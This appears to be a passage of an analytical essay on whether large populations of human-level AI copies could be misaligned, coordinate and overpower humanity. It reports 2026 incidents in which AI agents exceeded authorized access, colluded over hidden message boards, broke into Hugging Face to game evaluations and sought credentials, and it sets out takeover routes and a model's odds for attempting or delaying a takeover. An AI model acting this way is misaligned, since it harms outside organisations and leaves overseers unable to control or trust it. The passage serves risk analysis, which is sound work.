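One reason companies run few copies today is that people still have to direct the agents. Over the six months that OpenAI studied, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This limits how many agents a researcher can supervise at once. Human-level AI would largely remove this limit, since by definition it would need about as much supervision as a skilled colleague, and some copies could supervise others. The small number of copies running today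 is therefore weak evidence about how many companies would run after reaching human level.

### A larger workforce without an explosion

Diminishing returns to research can prevent an intelligence explosion while the number of AI workers keeps rising. The standard growth model describes what Ord calls a "labour explosion", meaning more AI workers rather than cleverer ones. If returns to research effort (r) are below 1, the workforce keeps growing, but at a falling rate.

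For example, suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. Efficiency is initially growing at a pace that would double it every 4.5 months. Let λ, the gain from extra researchers, be 0.7 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, be 1. Then r is 0.7, well below the threshold for acceleration. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^(−0.3), where A is efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before.
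2. The initial growth rate, g, is ln(2)/4.5, or about 0.154 per month.
3. If A starts at 1, its value after t months is (1 + 0.3 · g · t)^(1/0.3).
4. After 36 months, the part in parentheses is 1 + 0.3 × 0.154 × 36, or about 2.66. Raising this to the power 1/0.3 gives about 26.

Progress slows throughout these three years, and by the end efficiency is doubling only about once every 12 months. Even so, the same chips can then run 26 times as many copies as at the start. If r were exactly 1, efficiency would keep doubling every 4.5 months, and after eight doublings in three years the chips could run 256 times as many copies.

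The table shows how the population grows for different values of r, with the same chips, the same initial pace and β = 1. In the last row, extra AI researchers add nothing, so research effort stays at its initial level while ideas get harder to find.

| r | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times | 40 times | 256 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 12 times | 26 times |
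| 0.4 | 3.5 times | 7 times | 11 times |
| 0 | 3 times | 5 times | 6.5 times |

Diminishing returns make a big difference to these numbers. Three years of growth would turn 7 million workers into about 1.8 billion if r were 1, about 180 million if it were 0.7, and about 46 million if it were 0. But the population would be large at any of these values. Even if human-level AI were so expensive that only 70,000 copies could run at first, about 1.8 million could run three years later if r were 0.7.

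The starting pace is the least certain part of the example, because past software progress may have depended partly on growing compute. If the initial pace on fixed hardware were half as fast, the population would grow about 7.5-fold instead of 26-fold when r is 0.7. But the 4.5-month figure measures training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues note that the efficiency of running models may be improving faster. They expect that, with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

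Developers might also use the efficiency gains to let each copy reason for longer, which would give them fewer but better workers. But they would probably also add hardware. If chip capacity continued to grow 3.4-fold a year, it would increase about 39-fold in three years, which is more than software contributes in the example with r at 0.7.

### Scarce compute and surplus workers

The objection about compute for experiments assumes a large AI workforce. The ceiling on research effort in Whitfill and Wu's model matters only if there are so many AI researchers that experiments become the scarce input. A critic who uses this objection to argue against an explosion therefore can't also use it to deny that there would be many copies.

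The objection also doesn't show that the surplus copies would be useless for other tasks. Writing ordinary software, running a business, persuading people and breaking into computer systems don't usually require large experiments on new AI models. If more copies could no longer speed up AI research, a company would have a reason to give them other work.

A shortage of experiments could still somewhat reduce the number of copies running, because AI researchers and their experiments use the same kinds of chips. OpenAI says that compute may limit its progress more as other bottlenecks ease. If so, it might do better to run fewer AI researchers and more experiments. It can reassign chips quickly. When OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August 2026, it cut the chips allocated to them in one set of training and research work by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the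 freed capacity.

Suppose a company went much further and moved nine-tenths of the chips it had been using to run models over to experiments. It would lose most of its income from customers, and Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers would fall to 700,000. That would still be about 70 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 10,000.

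## Would the copies be misaligned, and would they act together?

The growth model does not describe what AI systems are trying to achieve. Research bottlenecks can therefore affect the premises about motive and coordination only indirectly, by changing what AI systems could gain from seeking power or how long people have to correct the systems' goals.

### Why would AI be misaligned, and why would it seek power?

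The argument for misalignment starts from how developers train AI. They adjust a language model's parameters until its outputs score well on some measure, such as passing a program's tests or pleasing human raters, but they don't write a goal into it. The measure only approximates what they want, so a model that cheats can score as well as one that does the job. Many different goals can also produce the same good behavior in training but different behavior in new situations. And a model that detects that it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

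This shows only that training could go wrong. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mentions several ways it might not. Developers' control over AI's goals, though imperfect, may be enough to ensure a minimal respect for people. Training might also give AI firm rules against harming anyone, or companies might refuse to deploy systems that lack such respect.

The argument for power-seeking is again the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher Adam Bales follows Carlsmith in using "power" to mean roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Money is an example, and because more of it usually helps more, an AI may never stop seeking it. Bales takes the argument seriously but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

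Thorstad criticizes this argument separately from the claims about growth. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, he examines mathematical results meant to show that artificial agents would probably seek power, and argues that the leading ones don't show this. More broadly, he argues that even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that AI systems would pursue it so far that they disempowered humanity.

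Thorstad is right that this step needs its own argument. Seeking power has drawbacks, and an AI that only wants to finish an hour's work would gain little from controlling a government. The argument is much stronger for an AI that cares about the state of the world years from now and always prefers more of something to less. Whether training produces such goals is an empirical question that neither Thorstad's criticism nor the argument it targets can settle.

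### Would an AI that expects to fail still try?

The first indirect link runs from power to motive. Suppose a misaligned AI can either cooperate with people or try to take control. Let p be its chance of success, W the value it places on winning, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of cooperating. Trying is worthwhile only if:

p · W + (1−p) · F > C, which means p > (C−F) / (W−F)

If taking over is worth 100 to the AI, cooperating 20 and failing 0, it should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 20%. If people made cooperation worth 50, the threshold would rise to 50%. Research bottlenecks could keep the chance of success low, because a superintelligence might be nearly certain to win, whereas a group of human-level AIs would face opponents about as clever as they are.

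But a low chance of success deters an AI only if it has something to lose. If cooperating is worth 2, because developers plan to retrain or delete the AI anyway, a 3% chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

An AI could also wait. Suppose it has a 25% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in two years, when there are more copies and people rely on them more. If it were sure that it or a successor with the same goals would still be running then, it would do better to wait. But developers replace their models often. If its goals have only a 30% chance of surviving that long, waiting gives it an 18% chance of success overall, which is worse than acting now. Waiting is better only if its goals have more than about a 42% chance of surviving.

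Slower AI progress could make a misaligned AI either more or less likely to wait for a better opportunity to act. Developers might replace models less often, which would make waiting safer, but the AI's chances of success would also improve more slowly, so it would gain less by waiting. A misaligned AI that is waiting behaves much like an aligned one, so a long period without incident would be only weak evidence that the AIs are aligned.

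AI systems might also compromise with people, because fighting is risky and destroys things that both sides want. They might value stable laws, since laws that protect people's property could also protect theirs from rival AIs and newer models. A capable AI might then do better by earning money lawfully than by attacking its customers. However, AI systems don't currently own their earnings, so they gain little from lawful work. And a coalition of AIs strong enough to win could keep rules among its members and exclude people.

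The objection about physical limits supports the case for compromise. As long as AI needs people to build chip factories, run power stations and repair machines, people have something to offer, and an AI that won a fight might lose its hardware supply. This gives human-level AI a stronger reason to bargain than a superintelligence with its own robot factories would have. That reason weakens as robots improve, and it gives AI no incentive to be honest while it bargains.

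### What did AI systems do in 2026?

In late 2025, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most existing models "pretty well aligned" (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after full reflection over those a typical human would. But he was very worried about future systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides more troubling evidence. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from other kinds of tests and from training, found no other cases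 as severe.

In most of the 481 million transcripts, the models probably had little opportunity to do anything like what they did in the four cases, so the low count is less reassuring than it sounds. The results were much worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

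Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents count as misalignment as defined here, because the models did things that their developers and users would oppose. But the models were trying too hard to finish an assigned task, which is different from wanting control over people. El Louadi claims that measured alignment failures fall every year. Even if that is true on average, the worst failures could become more serious, because more capable models can do more damage.

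The best outside assessment of whether current models have more dangerous goals is a review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) by three METR researchers. The report argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice and that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

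Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic doesn't carry over to human-level AI. If current models are safe mostly because they can't do enough harm, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and the argument from human-level AI assumes they have become more capable. Research bottlenecks could make the reassurance last longer by delaying human-level AI, but they wouldn't improve the models' goals.

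### Would slower progress give researchers time to fix AI's goals?

The second indirect link is that slower progress gives alignment researchers more time, though the same bottlenecks could slow their work too. Good ideas about alignment may also get harder to find, and alignment experiments on large models need the same scarce chips. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well as the rest of the field. But if a shortage of experiments made a million AI researchers little better than a thousand at improving AI, it might also stop them from making AI safer.

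If bottlenecks stretch one year of AI progress into five but also make alignment research five times slower, alignment researchers would know no more when human-level AI arrived than they would have without the bottlenecks. The extra years help only if the bottlenecks slow alignment research less than they slow AI progress.

Many alignment experiments study models that already exist, so they don't need a new three-month training run. But researchers trying to make AI more capable usually have a test that shows whether they succeeded, and alignment researchers often don't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Without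 a reliable measure, researchers could spend five extra years producing models that get better test results but are no safer.

Developers can also slow down on purpose while keeping alignment research at full speed. Such a slowdown helps alignment more than an equally long one caused by a chip shortage, provided that the company gives the freed chips and staff to safety work. Cotra says that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

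### The Hugging Face incident

The most direct evidence about coordination comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August, on the same day as an outside investigation, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a detailed account based on six days at OpenAI by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

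OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer security tasks, intending each to work alone. But the people who designed the tasks estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that all the agents could reach. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their work. They got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data.

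The agents organized themselves quickly. One with a large compute budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of that work to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also invented rules for pausing or vetoing actions. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

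Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the others something. Agents that already expected to fail had the least to lose. One with plenty of budget left reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "near zero", so sacrificing them was rational. Another canceled a similar experiment because it estimated that the risk to its own task was above 10% and the likely benefit was lower. Both decisions fit the calculation above, in which an agent with little to lose accepts worse odds.

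Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although many recognized that it was outside their task. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

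These events show that separate copies can act together against their developer's wishes without a superintelligent leader or a developer's help. This happened more than once. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. It erased one board on July 6, but a day after the agents restarted, new agents were already exchanging messages.

The incident is much weaker evidence of lasting shared aims. The agents cooperated largely because each wanted to pass a test and believed it couldn't do so honestly. Copies doing the accounts of a thousand different businesses wouldn't have that in common. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. When one search at Hugging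 Face produced nothing useful, the main coordinator seems to have lost interest. The agents often tried to get around automated security checks but showed little sign of trying to hide from people.

Two details are more worrying. In the same analysis, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. Their final goal was only to pass a test, yet they sought access useful for many purposes, as one would expect from the argument for power-seeking. Projects could also outlast the agents that started them. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more budget. A later group found the board after July 13 and adopted its system of signatures. A group might therefore keep pursuing an aim even if no member ran for more than a few days, as long as its records survived.

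Nobody knows how far these findings generalize. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI said it had not intended for production, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behavior. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about agents that included copies of itself.

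### Do more copies always help?

In the growth model, λ is below 1 if extra researchers get in one another's way. That doesn't imply that crowding would also weaken a hostile group of AIs, because λ describes only research. The effect of extra copies on other work depends on how well that work can be divided among them.

Some tasks divide almost perfectly among copies. If a thousand copies each try to deceive a different person, they hardly get in one another's way, so two thousand can approach about twice as many people. Extra copies help little when a task's steps must happen in sequence, for the same reason that Trammell's engineers can't double a factory's output in ten minutes.

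When many copies search for a single weakness, most of their work is redundant, but the group needs only one success. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of finding the weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^n. With p at 0.1%, a thousand copies have a 63% chance and five thousand have more than a 99% chance. The group can then share the discovery with every member at once. Human organizations can't copy a discovery into every employee's work as easily.

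This calculation depends on the copies being independent, which copies of one model are not. If there is a 50% chance that the solution requires an idea none of them would ever have, even a billion copies have at most a 50% chance of success.

The Hugging Face incident includes an example of such a shared error. The agents worked out early on how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

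They also fought over shared resources and duplicated work, which the coordinator complained about. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody answered. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent can never see how its work is scored, because it stops running when it submits. With help from others, one agent left behind a program that reported part of the scoring process to those still running. In work like this, running a second copy can achieve things that running one copy for longer can't.

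Secrecy gets harder as a group grows. If every copy has an independent 0.1% chance of warning people, a group of 1,200 has about a 30% chance of keeping its secret, while a group of 10,000 has almost no chance. Even if the true rate were 0.2%, about 1,300 transcripts could contain no warnings, and a conspiracy of 10,000 would include about 20 informers. But the copies' similarity makes secrecy easier, because if they tend to make the same choice in the same situation, either many of them would warn people or none would.

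### Whose side would each copy be on?

Having the same goal doesn't always give two copies a reason to cooperate. If each copy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, they want the same outcome. If each wants to maximize its own score, their goals can conflict, just as two people who both want to win a race are rivals. The sacrifices in July suggest that the agents' goals were at least partly of the first kind, although in some cases the agents lost little because they had already given up on their own tasks.

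Copies also receive different instructions. One may work for a bank and another for its competitor, and developers train them to serve whoever they are working for. To act together, misaligned copies would have to put a shared aim ahead of those instructions. Models from different AI companies have even less in common, since they are trained separately and may have unrelated goals. Both models in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI, so the incident gives no evidence about cooperation across companies.

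Bales suggests that cooperation among AIs will depend partly on whether they can reason well enough to cooperate, whether people have something to offer an alliance with AI, and whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. The July agents met the first condition on a small scale. They also had an advantage on the third, because they could exchange files and working programs within minutes. But they couldn't easily verify who had written a message until they introduced signatures, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

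People can try to exploit these divisions by offering an AI a reward for reporting a plot. The offer is more attractive if the plot is likely to fail, so the research-bottleneck objections affect coordination as well as motive. Limits on AI's power make joining a conspiracy less appealing and betraying it more so. A critic can fairly use this to lower the probability of the coordination premise, but it is not safe to assume that AIs will act on these incentives, because many of the July agents joined an attack with no clear idea of how it would help them.

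### Would a coordinated population still be human-level?

Critics could object that millions of AIs working together smoothly would not be human-level at all, so the argument has brought superintelligence back under another name. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster.
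- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general areas.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

More copies of a human-level AI wouldn't by themselves produce quality superintelligence. A thousand average chess players voting on each move don't play as well as a world champion, and a group of copies might similarly fail at a problem that requires one exceptional insight.

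Current AI has a smaller speed advantage than it seems to. At 35 tokens a second, a copy produces text about four times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. But GPT-5 typically used so many tokens that, at this speed, work that takes a person an hour would take it between 48 minutes and eight hours. Developers can run models faster at a higher price, and a copy doesn't need sleep, but it would still be far from doing a year's work in a day.

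The possibility to take seriously is that the copies would together form a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's standard for this is high, because they would have to outperform existing cognitive systems such as companies, governments and the whole scientific community, which can already do things that no individual can. The 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate would not meet that standard through numbers alone, but several hundred million might if they shared discoveries instantly and pursued one aim.

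The critic is therefore partly right, since the largest and best-coordinated populations could be superintelligent in Bostrom's collective sense. But a population can reach that point without any member becoming smarter or progress in AI research accelerating. It needs enough chips and a way of working together. Evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule this out, though a shortage of chips or electricity could.

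Some people who warn about superintelligence think comparing AI copies to a human population is misleading. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one running copy need not resemble one person and that AI could become far more capable than any human. It also acknowledges that today's fleets of AI are not "all working in harmony". AI that stays at human level can't make up for poor coordination by being much cleverer than its opponents. The premise that copies would coordinate therefore matters more to the argument from human-level AI than to the argument from an intelligence explosion, in which a single system might be enough.

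## Could a large population of human-level AIs overpower humanity?

Whether a great many misaligned copies working together could disempower humanity depends partly on what counts as disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent, but it could leave nearly everyone alive. Extinction is its most extreme form. A catastrophe that killed a huge number of people but left the survivors free to rebuild wouldn't by itself make the premise about power true.

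More deaths don't always mean a harder task. Killing a billion people might be easier than controlling eight billion for good.

### Karnofsky's routes to power

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky says that AIs could "defeat" humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He expects people to give AIs most of the power they would need to do this. Because AI is profitable, companies and governments would give it a growing role in management, transport and the armed forces. Misaligned AIs would mostly behave well during this time. Karnofsky compares them to a discontented population that avoids hopeless revolts and waits for a chance to win together.

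The AIs would have one obvious weakness. If people realized what was happening, they could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- **Money.** AIs could earn it by trading in financial markets or developing new technology, then use it to buy property and rent computers.
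- **Human allies.** AIs could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover. The allies could own the headquarters on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize.
- **Hijacked servers.** AIs could exploit security holes in a company's systems so that they seemed to be working for the company while they pursued their own plans.
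- **Military equipment.** AIs that already operated drones and other weapons could defend some territory, or make a deal with a government that would protect them.

The headquarters wouldn't have to defeat every army immediately. If it had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could use that time to build up military equipment, develop weapons or break into computer systems around the world.

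Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the danger by running only a few copies. If computers were still easy to rent, one escaped AI could make money, rent some, and copy itself onto them.

### Does it matter that AIs have no bodies?

Karnofsky replies that AIs could get people and machines to act for them. Someone working from home can hire staff, lease a building and order equipment, and human-level AI could do the same.

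This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software can't affect the physical world. But the AIs would then depend on human helpers, who can quit, ask questions or call the police. Karnofsky points out that the several hundred million AI copies in his scenario would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. The comparison is misleading, because a copy running on a server can't guard a building or repair a cable.

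Physical limits also make a large headquarters hard to hide. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. Epoch AI estimates that 7 million digital workers need the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips. Each H100 can draw about 700 watts, so the full set would use over 300 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, but an electricity company would still notice a customer close to that size. The AIs would be better off staying on their employers' servers, where their power use wouldn't look suspicious, although people could switch them off there.

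Money is a weaker constraint, but it is still limited. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay by José Luis Ricón, mentions a ransomware business (one that locks up victims' data and demands payment) with revenue of nearly $100 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $1 to $10 for an hour of a software engineer's work, $100 million would pay for 5,000 to 50,000 digital workers for a year, at 2,000 hours each. That would be a serious criminal organization, but it wouldn't come close to rivaling human civilization.

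Honest work could bring in much more, since companies pay human engineers several times as much per hour as the AI would cost. But the companies that run the AIs would normally keep the income. Prices would also fall as millions of copies offered the same services. Karnofsky thinks the AIs' combined "virtual economy" could match or exceed the human one. Even then, the AIs wouldn't gain much power unless they controlled the income.

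### A sceptic's version

Ricón finds many stories about AI takeover hard to believe, so he removes the parts that sound most like science fiction. He assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI can improve itself only slightly, and that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled con artist. He then gives the AI an explicitly harmful goal and concludes that it would still be dangerous because of its speed, memory and ability to plan.

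His argument supports the claim that catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But the AI he describes is well above human level. It can do any mental task a living person can, about 100 times faster, and it understands the world far more accurately than people do. He compares it to Google with a staff who think at that speed, remember as much as they like and communicate by telepathy. A population of human-level AIs might have some of these advantages, but someone would have to show that it had enough of them to overpower humanity.

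Ricón also disagrees with Karnofsky about the importance of numbers. He thinks one sufficiently capable system would be enough, and that Karnofsky overestimates how many copies could run because he ignores the memory each one needs. The second criticism goes too far, since a model loaded into memory once can serve many users at once.

Ricón's most important point for the premise about power is that, without nanotechnology, AI would need either human cooperation or a fair number of general-purpose robots to gain a meaningful advantage. He doubts that anyone could design great robots without trial and error and experts on the ground.

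### Are ordinary abilities enough?

Thorstad's second hurdle for arguments that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis is to explain how less powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He follows Bostrom in counting as existential catastrophes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. If the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of this, it is fair to ask how AIs could achieve it through hacking, money and influence.

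The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good argument against the claim that AIs could easily cause human extinction. It is less convincing against disempowerment, which depends on who holds power afterward. The survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, and their enemies would be rebuilding too. If AIs won a conflict, people would face an organized opponent that could keep them from recovering.

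Military coups show that a small group can take over a country by seizing institutions that people already obey, without killing most of the population or inventing a new weapon. Persuasion, money and access to communications may be more useful for this than the ability to destroy cities. But no coup has captured the whole world, and even long dictatorships end. An argument for lasting disempowerment has to explain how AIs would get from controlling a few companies or one government to controlling everything, and how they would keep that control.

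Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown and then gather enough resources to win, but he doesn't explain this in much detail. His examples, which he calls "necessarily speculative", show that AIs would have several ways to begin, but not that any of these would lead to worldwide victory.

People who worry about superintelligence sometimes reply that nobody should expect to predict its plan, an idea Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. For example, a beginner who plays Go against the program AlphaGo can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Ricón accepts this for games and software, but thinks it is less true of the physical world, whose basic laws we know.

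Defenders of the argument from human-level AI can't rely on this reply, because it assumes that the AI is much cleverer than its opponents. AIs with roughly human abilities would have to win through numbers, speed, coordination or control of resources. Thorstad is therefore right to ask for details of how they would do this, which nobody has yet fully explained.

### Which routes need slow research or construction?

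Research-bottleneck objections are much stronger against ways of gaining power that need years of experiments and building than against ways that use what already exists.

| Means of gaining power | What AIs would need | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, fraud, computer intrusion and control of administration | Chips, and access to people and networks | A shortage of chips limits the number of copies |
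| Turning existing weapons and robots to new purposes | Access to the equipment, some testing, and people to maintain it | Physical limits apply in part |
| New weapons, robot armies and an industry that runs without people | Laboratories, factories, energy and much trial and error | Diminishing returns, delays in experiments and physical limits all apply |

Persuasion, fraud and intrusion don't depend on scientific discoveries. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on existing models and took less than a week. Diminishing returns to AI research might stop later models from becoming much better hackers, but wouldn't remove the skills models already have.

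These methods have limits. Ricón notes that the computers controlling nuclear power stations are generally not connected to the internet. The Stuxnet attack got past this kind of isolation, though, and destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. He also thinks the big data centers that would be AIs' main targets are fairly secure, although some of his reviewers were less confident.

Persuasion depends heavily on what people already want. Ricón points out that Hitler's speeches worked on a public already angry about Germany's position after the First World War. He argues that no amount of skill could have convinced Germans that paperclips were the only thing worth making. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs could make most people adopt their goals. But AIs would often need only obedience or paid help. For example, a landlord can rent out a warehouse without knowing what the tenant plans to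 do.

Control of administration may matter more than any of these. If AIs approved payments, assigned staff and passed on orders, they could influence an organization without breaking into it. How people might hand over that much control depends on how they respond to AI, but AIs wouldn't need a new factory or weapon to use it.

Existing machines could also give AIs some physical force. RAND, a US policy research organization, warns that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but today's robots would make a poor army. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, says that manufacturers produced about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. They also made 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids, which customers mostly bought for research or marketing.

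The 16 million drones made that year are more worrying, because drones need no new research and some already have military uses. But they need charging, repairs and supplies, so a force of drones would still depend on people.

New weapons and new industries take much longer. Even a million AI scientists would have to wait for physical tests of their designs. Building an industry also takes time, however much money is available. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, despite huge government funding.

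If AIs could win only by developing new weapons or robot armies, the research-bottleneck objections would make it much less likely that they could overpower humanity in the first years of human-level AI. The objections would make little difference if persuasion, hacking and existing equipment were enough.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to answer this question. He describes their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by examining how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They asked whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted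 only the death of every human being as success.

**Nuclear weapons.** The team concluded that AI probably couldn't cause extinction even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. There are too few to target everyone directly or to make all farmland unusable with radiation. Burning cities and forests would also produce less smoke than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered extinction by engineered pandemic plausible but very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that spared only one person in a million would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle is that the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

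The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organize their production on an enormous scale and evade international monitoring.

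The study is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. It found extinction extremely hard to achieve but could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change. It also identified four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident.

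The study set a deliberately high bar. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the study found AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it the wrong instructions, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The study's argument about survivors does not rule out a mass-casualty catastrophe. A disease that killed half the population would leave four billion people dead, even though the human species would survive.

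The study also provides little information about disempowerment. An AI trying to take control would still need influence over physical systems, human help and secrecy, at least at first. But it wouldn't have to operate without people, because they would still be alive and could work for it. It could also leave remote communities alone if they were too weak to challenge it.

Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied to the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that the study treats extinction as something AI must achieve from its present position. The group argues that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked, and could order some people to kill others, as has happened in past genocides. This is a good reason to treat extinction as a possible result of disempowerment. But the argument starts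 with AI already in control, so it doesn't show how human-level AIs could take control.

### Why would AIs kill the people who run the power stations?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, calls such an act suicide for the AI, since people make its chips, repair its cooling equipment, and run the power plants that supply its servers.

Ricón similarly doesn't expect an AI to begin with a deadly pandemic or nuclear war, because it would at first need people to get physical resources. It might threaten mass harm instead, but a credible threat would reveal that the AI existed, and governments might refuse to give in.

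This protection would end if AI became self-sufficient, which Cotra (2026) defines in *Self-sufficient AI* as a population of AIs being able to survive and keep growing without any human help. In an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that such AIs could keep their power plants running, repair broken equipment and mine new resources even if all humans died of a plague. In January 2026, she considered self-sufficient AI plausible within five to ten years.

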